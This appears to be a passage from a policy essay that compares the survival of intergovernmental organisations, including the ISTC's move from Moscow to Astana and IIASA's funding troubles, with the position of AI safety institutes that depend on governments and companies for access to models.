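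In a 2018 study, Gray asked whether organisations that survive still do anything useful. She classified 70 economic organisations for each year from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as an economic model predicted from their wealth, distance and historical ties. Nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which remained active although their members traded less than predicted. Trade is a rough measure of usefulness because it also depends on recessions and wars, which a secretariat cannot control. Gray also acknowledges that an organisation may do well at something new. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on trade but became effective at peacekeeping.

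In Gray's study, organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real authority and worked in an attractive city. She used the city's appeal in place of direct evidence of staff quality, and measured it by the hardship pay the US State Department offers there. The Caribbean Community, for example, has struggled to recruit senior officials to its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana.

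Debre and Dijkstra compared large organisations, which they defined as those with more than 50 permanent staff, to smaller ones. Of the 150 organisations in their sample, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation. For the period since 1945, they estimated a coefficient of −2.22, so a large organisation's risk of dying was about a ninth of a similar small one's (e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11). If a small organisation had a 2 per cent chance of dying in a given year, a large one would have about a 0.2 per cent chance.

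These figures may exaggerate how much a large staff protects an organisation. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of the gaps concerned those that had failed. They counted an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in other records, so some of the failed ones may have been larger than the data suggest.

A large staff can plausibly help an institution when the United States stops funding it. Debre and Dijkstra describe how the UN agency for Palestinian refugees lobbied other governments for money after it lost American funding in 2018. UNESCO's staff also led the response when American contributions stopped in 2011.

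Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after major political upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked on computing and closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it. AI safety institutes also work in a fast-changing field with a growing number of rivals, so this may be the most worrying of the four cases for them.

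These studies cover intergovernmental bodies with a secretariat or headquarters. They exclude IIASA because its members were not governments, and they would also exclude the Network because it appears to have no secretariat or common budget. National institutes such as CAISI are different too, because one government can close or reorganise them.

### The science centre that had to leave Russia

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) kept its funding but lost Russia, the country it was founded to work in. Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Union agreed to create it in November 1992 (ISTC, 2022). The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were short of work. The centre, based in Moscow, paid them to do civilian research so that they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge.

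The Moscow science centre had far more money than IIASA. Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*, reports an annual budget of more than $70 million by 2001 and total foreign contributions of over $1 billion. More than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part. As the centre's first director, Schweitzer naturally thinks well of it, but these numbers show that it was very active.

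Its legal position was weaker, because the Russian parliament would not ratify the agreement and the centre operated on a provisional basis for 18 years. By 2006 Russian officials were losing interest. They argued that Russia had recovered, that the scientists had moved to civilian work, and that it no longer needed foreign programmes inside its national security establishment. Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that nobody in the Russian government would take responsibility for the centre.

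Russia's president ordered the withdrawal in August 2010. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, and the secretariat moved to Astana in Kazakhstan. The remaining members signed a new agreement there that December, which broadened the centre's task to limiting the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge and materials worldwide.

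The centre still exists and runs programmes, so a count of closed organisations would leave it out, but it no longer does its original job in Russia. Russian officials would say that it had finished that job, and they may have been largely right. Either way, the other members could not have continued the work without Russia's permission to enter its weapons laboratories.

This makes the Moscow centre a closer comparison for the AI safety institutes than IIASA. The centre needed access to sensitive work in one country, and neither money nor the support of other governments could replace that country's consent. But it had an advantage over the institutes, because Russian laboratories badly needed its grants during the 1990s, while the leading AI companies do not need a safety institute's money.

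### Where the comparison with AI fails

IIASA needed no access to secret or commercial systems, so a demographer in Vienna could still model an ageing population from published statistics after the American government stopped funding the institute. UK AISI, by contrast, cannot build its own copy of Mythos 5. If it lost its government funding, private donors could pay its staff or buy computers, but no donation would have given it a licence under the June 2026 order.

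The United States also had less control over IIASA's subject than it has over AI. It supplied a third of the institute's budget and many good researchers, but every member country had forests, rivers and power stations, whereas most of the strongest AI models belong to a few American companies.

IIASA was also able to wait about seven years for the White House to agree to support it fully again, because its research on slow changes in climate or population remained useful throughout. An AI safety institute that lost access to new models for that long would probably lose its expertise as well, since its staff would be studying systems that hardly anyone used.

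A private substitute would also be less useful in the Network. If CAISI left, an American non-profit such as METR could join exercises on open-weight models without a licence, provided the other members agreed to admit a private body. But it would still depend on the companies for access to closed models.

IIASA protected itself against spies by holding nothing worth stealing. An AI safety institute cannot do the same, because its testers handle models with the safeguards turned off and keep records of how to break those safeguards. It could publish all its work and leave its doors unlocked only if it gave up the tests governments most want from it.
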